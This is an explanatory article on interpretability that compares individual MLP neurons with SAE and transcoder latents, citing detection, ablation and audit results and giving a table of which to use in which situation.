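Latents have their clearest advantage on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "public health". Single neurons seemed to detect the phrases almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.988. But when the researchers looked up the passage that most strongly activated each chosen neuron or latent, the phrase appeared in 75.6 percent of the latents' passages and almost none of the neurons'. A neuron can separate "social security" from the other phrases in a test and still respond far more strongly to text the test leaves out.

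Some transcoders score far below 75.6 percent. On Qwen3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder scored 2.6 percent and a Matryoshka version 21.7 percent, though both had the same AUC. Neurons do better where there are more of them. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits each MLP into many small ones and uses only a few per token. Its neurons passed the check for 20.1 percent of phrases.

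Latents can also separate meanings that individual neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 rather than one dedicated to red. Some transcoder latents in that layer combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. Nobody has shown that these combinations function as units in the model, but the latents are better for tracing the word "red" through it.

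### Goodfire's tests of individual neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations for each piece of text to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent.

They call this a modest effect. If each doubling of training compute lowers the loss by 3.4 percent, as in the earlier example, a 2.9 percent rise in loss is like training with a little over half the compute. The remaining 7.8 percent of neurons is also a lot to read. The previous version of the model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, runs 4,096 neurons from its selected experts in each of 40 layers. If the layout is the same, about 320 neurons per layer remain, or nearly 13,000 for each token.

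Tigges and colleagues then studied what neurons do, as well as the text that activates them. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped cases with similar roles into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one with nearly all of the causal effect. Two inputs that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same role in both. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

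AI agents wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it. The descriptions did well on three tests:

- **Detection:** a judge could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- **Simulation:** predicted activations, put in place of the neuron's real strong activations, restored 73 percent of the damage that could be restored after ablating it.
- **Synthesis:** agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text.

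Random text makes the first test easy, because it contains few near misses. The base-rate problem remains, though it is milder than for a rare latent. If a neuron fires strongly in 3 percent of passages and the judge misclassifies 5 percent of both active and inactive passages, 37 percent of the passages it flags would strongly activate the neuron.

The 73 percent is a share of only the ablation damage that the best possible simulation could undo. If ablation raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible simulation could undo 0.008 of that, a score of 73 percent means the predictions undo about 0.006. This is still a harder test than most published descriptions face, because the predictions have to be good enough for the model to use.

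Synthesis, like other tests that start from the description, can't reveal what else excites the neuron.

### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

In an October essay, Cammarata estimated from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neuron poles (one sign of one neuron) have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. He could not yet explain 2 to 4 percent. The OpenAI project he started in 2023 had found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

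As thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out, this is not a like-for-like rise. Hindustan Times reports a third figure, which makes the comparison easier to judge:

| | 2023 project | Re-audit | Qwen3-32B audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Units | 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | Neuron poles |
| Criterion | The project's most generous measure | One main meaning | One main job |
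| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The first two results come from the same network, so most of the rise must come from better tools, a more lenient criterion, or both, rather than from better models. Scoring the new descriptions by the old measure would help separate these two causes. Between the re-audit and the Qwen3 audit, both the model and the unit changed, and splitting neurons by sign should itself raise the share with a single function.

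Cammarata warns against relying on a single figure for the share of neurons with one function, because it changes with the threshold for counting weak activations. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one function depends on that threshold and on how broadly a function is defined. In small samples he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. That figure is not the share with a single function, since a neuron with three related functions would also count.

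### Objections to trusting neurons

Some OpenAI employees welcomed the essay as a historic advance, many interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic, and thezvi's view was somewhere in between. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He objects to the essay's loose definition of a single meaning and thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic.

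Defining a neuron's role by its effect on the output makes interpreting it less subjective. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. Its published description, which is based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention John.

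Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. This answers only part of Nanda's objection. A dictionary entry reading "promotes John" would be short and accurate, but someone using that neuron to detect discussion of the Bible would still get false alarms from security forums.

Weak activations are a harder problem because their effects can add up. A thousand neurons at 0.01 that all push the same way have twice the effect of one neuron at 5, and a dictionary of strong activations would miss them. The 92.2 percent experiment removed all the weak activations together, so its result limits how large their average effect can be, but the effect on a few tokens could still be large.

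Nanda also worries that neurons could mean something different in combination than they do separately. According to Hindustan Times, he gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks that, when they fire together, form part of a plan to take over the world. Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a correct description of every neuron wouldn't show which pairs matter.

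Circuit tracing is a partial answer, since it finds the neurons that act together on a given prompt. Shone and Dunlap add that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent concepts related to the fact. Both methods start from a behaviour already chosen for study, so neither guarantees the completeness Nanda asks for, and learned latents don't guarantee it either.

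The case for neurons is also weaker in early layers, where transcoders contain almost no copies of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic. But OpenAI's 2023 scores for GPT-2 XL fell in deeper layers, so the same pattern may not hold for all models.

All of this evidence concerns MLPs. A researcher who wants labelled units in the residual stream or the attention outputs has to use learned latents.

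### Which to use

Starting with neurons takes less work than starting with learned latents, because there is no dictionary to train and many neuron descriptions already exist. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models. If a model has no published descriptions, generating them would cost roughly 4.6 cents per neuron, based on Choi and colleagues' price.

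Neurons also make it easy to compare a fine-tuned model with its base version, because neuron 500 in one corresponds to neuron 500 in the other. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used such comparisons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also found that neurons chosen without labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but worse than a trained classifier. In their tests, these neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

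| Situation | Start with | Reason or precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream or attention output | SAE latents | There are no neurons to read |
| Early MLP layers | Transcoder latents | Check important ones against a second seed |
| Middle and late MLP layers | Neurons, split by sign | The most active and stable latents are often copies of them |
| Mixture-of-experts model | Neurons | A transcoder would have to be enormous |
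| Tracing a behaviour through the MLPs | Neurons ranked by RelP | Attention needs a separate explanation |
| Rare phrase or narrow concept | Latents from a wide dictionary | Read the strongest examples, because a high AUC can mislead |
| Concept spread over a few mixed neurons | Transcoder latents | Test whether later layers use the combination |
| Effects of fine-tuning | Neurons | Compare the same neuron in both models |
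| Little money or computing power | Neurons with published descriptions | Test the few that matter on new text |

For mixture-of-experts models, Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend against transcoders with fewer than four latents per neuron. An MLP layer in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has about 132,000 neurons across all its experts, so a transcoder would need more than half a million latents for that layer alone.

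If the table doesn't settle which to use, a small trial can. The researcher collects a hundred labelled passages, uses half of them to pick the best neuron pole and the best latent, and compares the two on the other half. The researcher then reads ordinary text that activates each unit, both moderately and most strongly, and ablates each unit to see what changes. For most late-layer concepts, the chosen latent may well turn out to be a copy of the chosen neuron.
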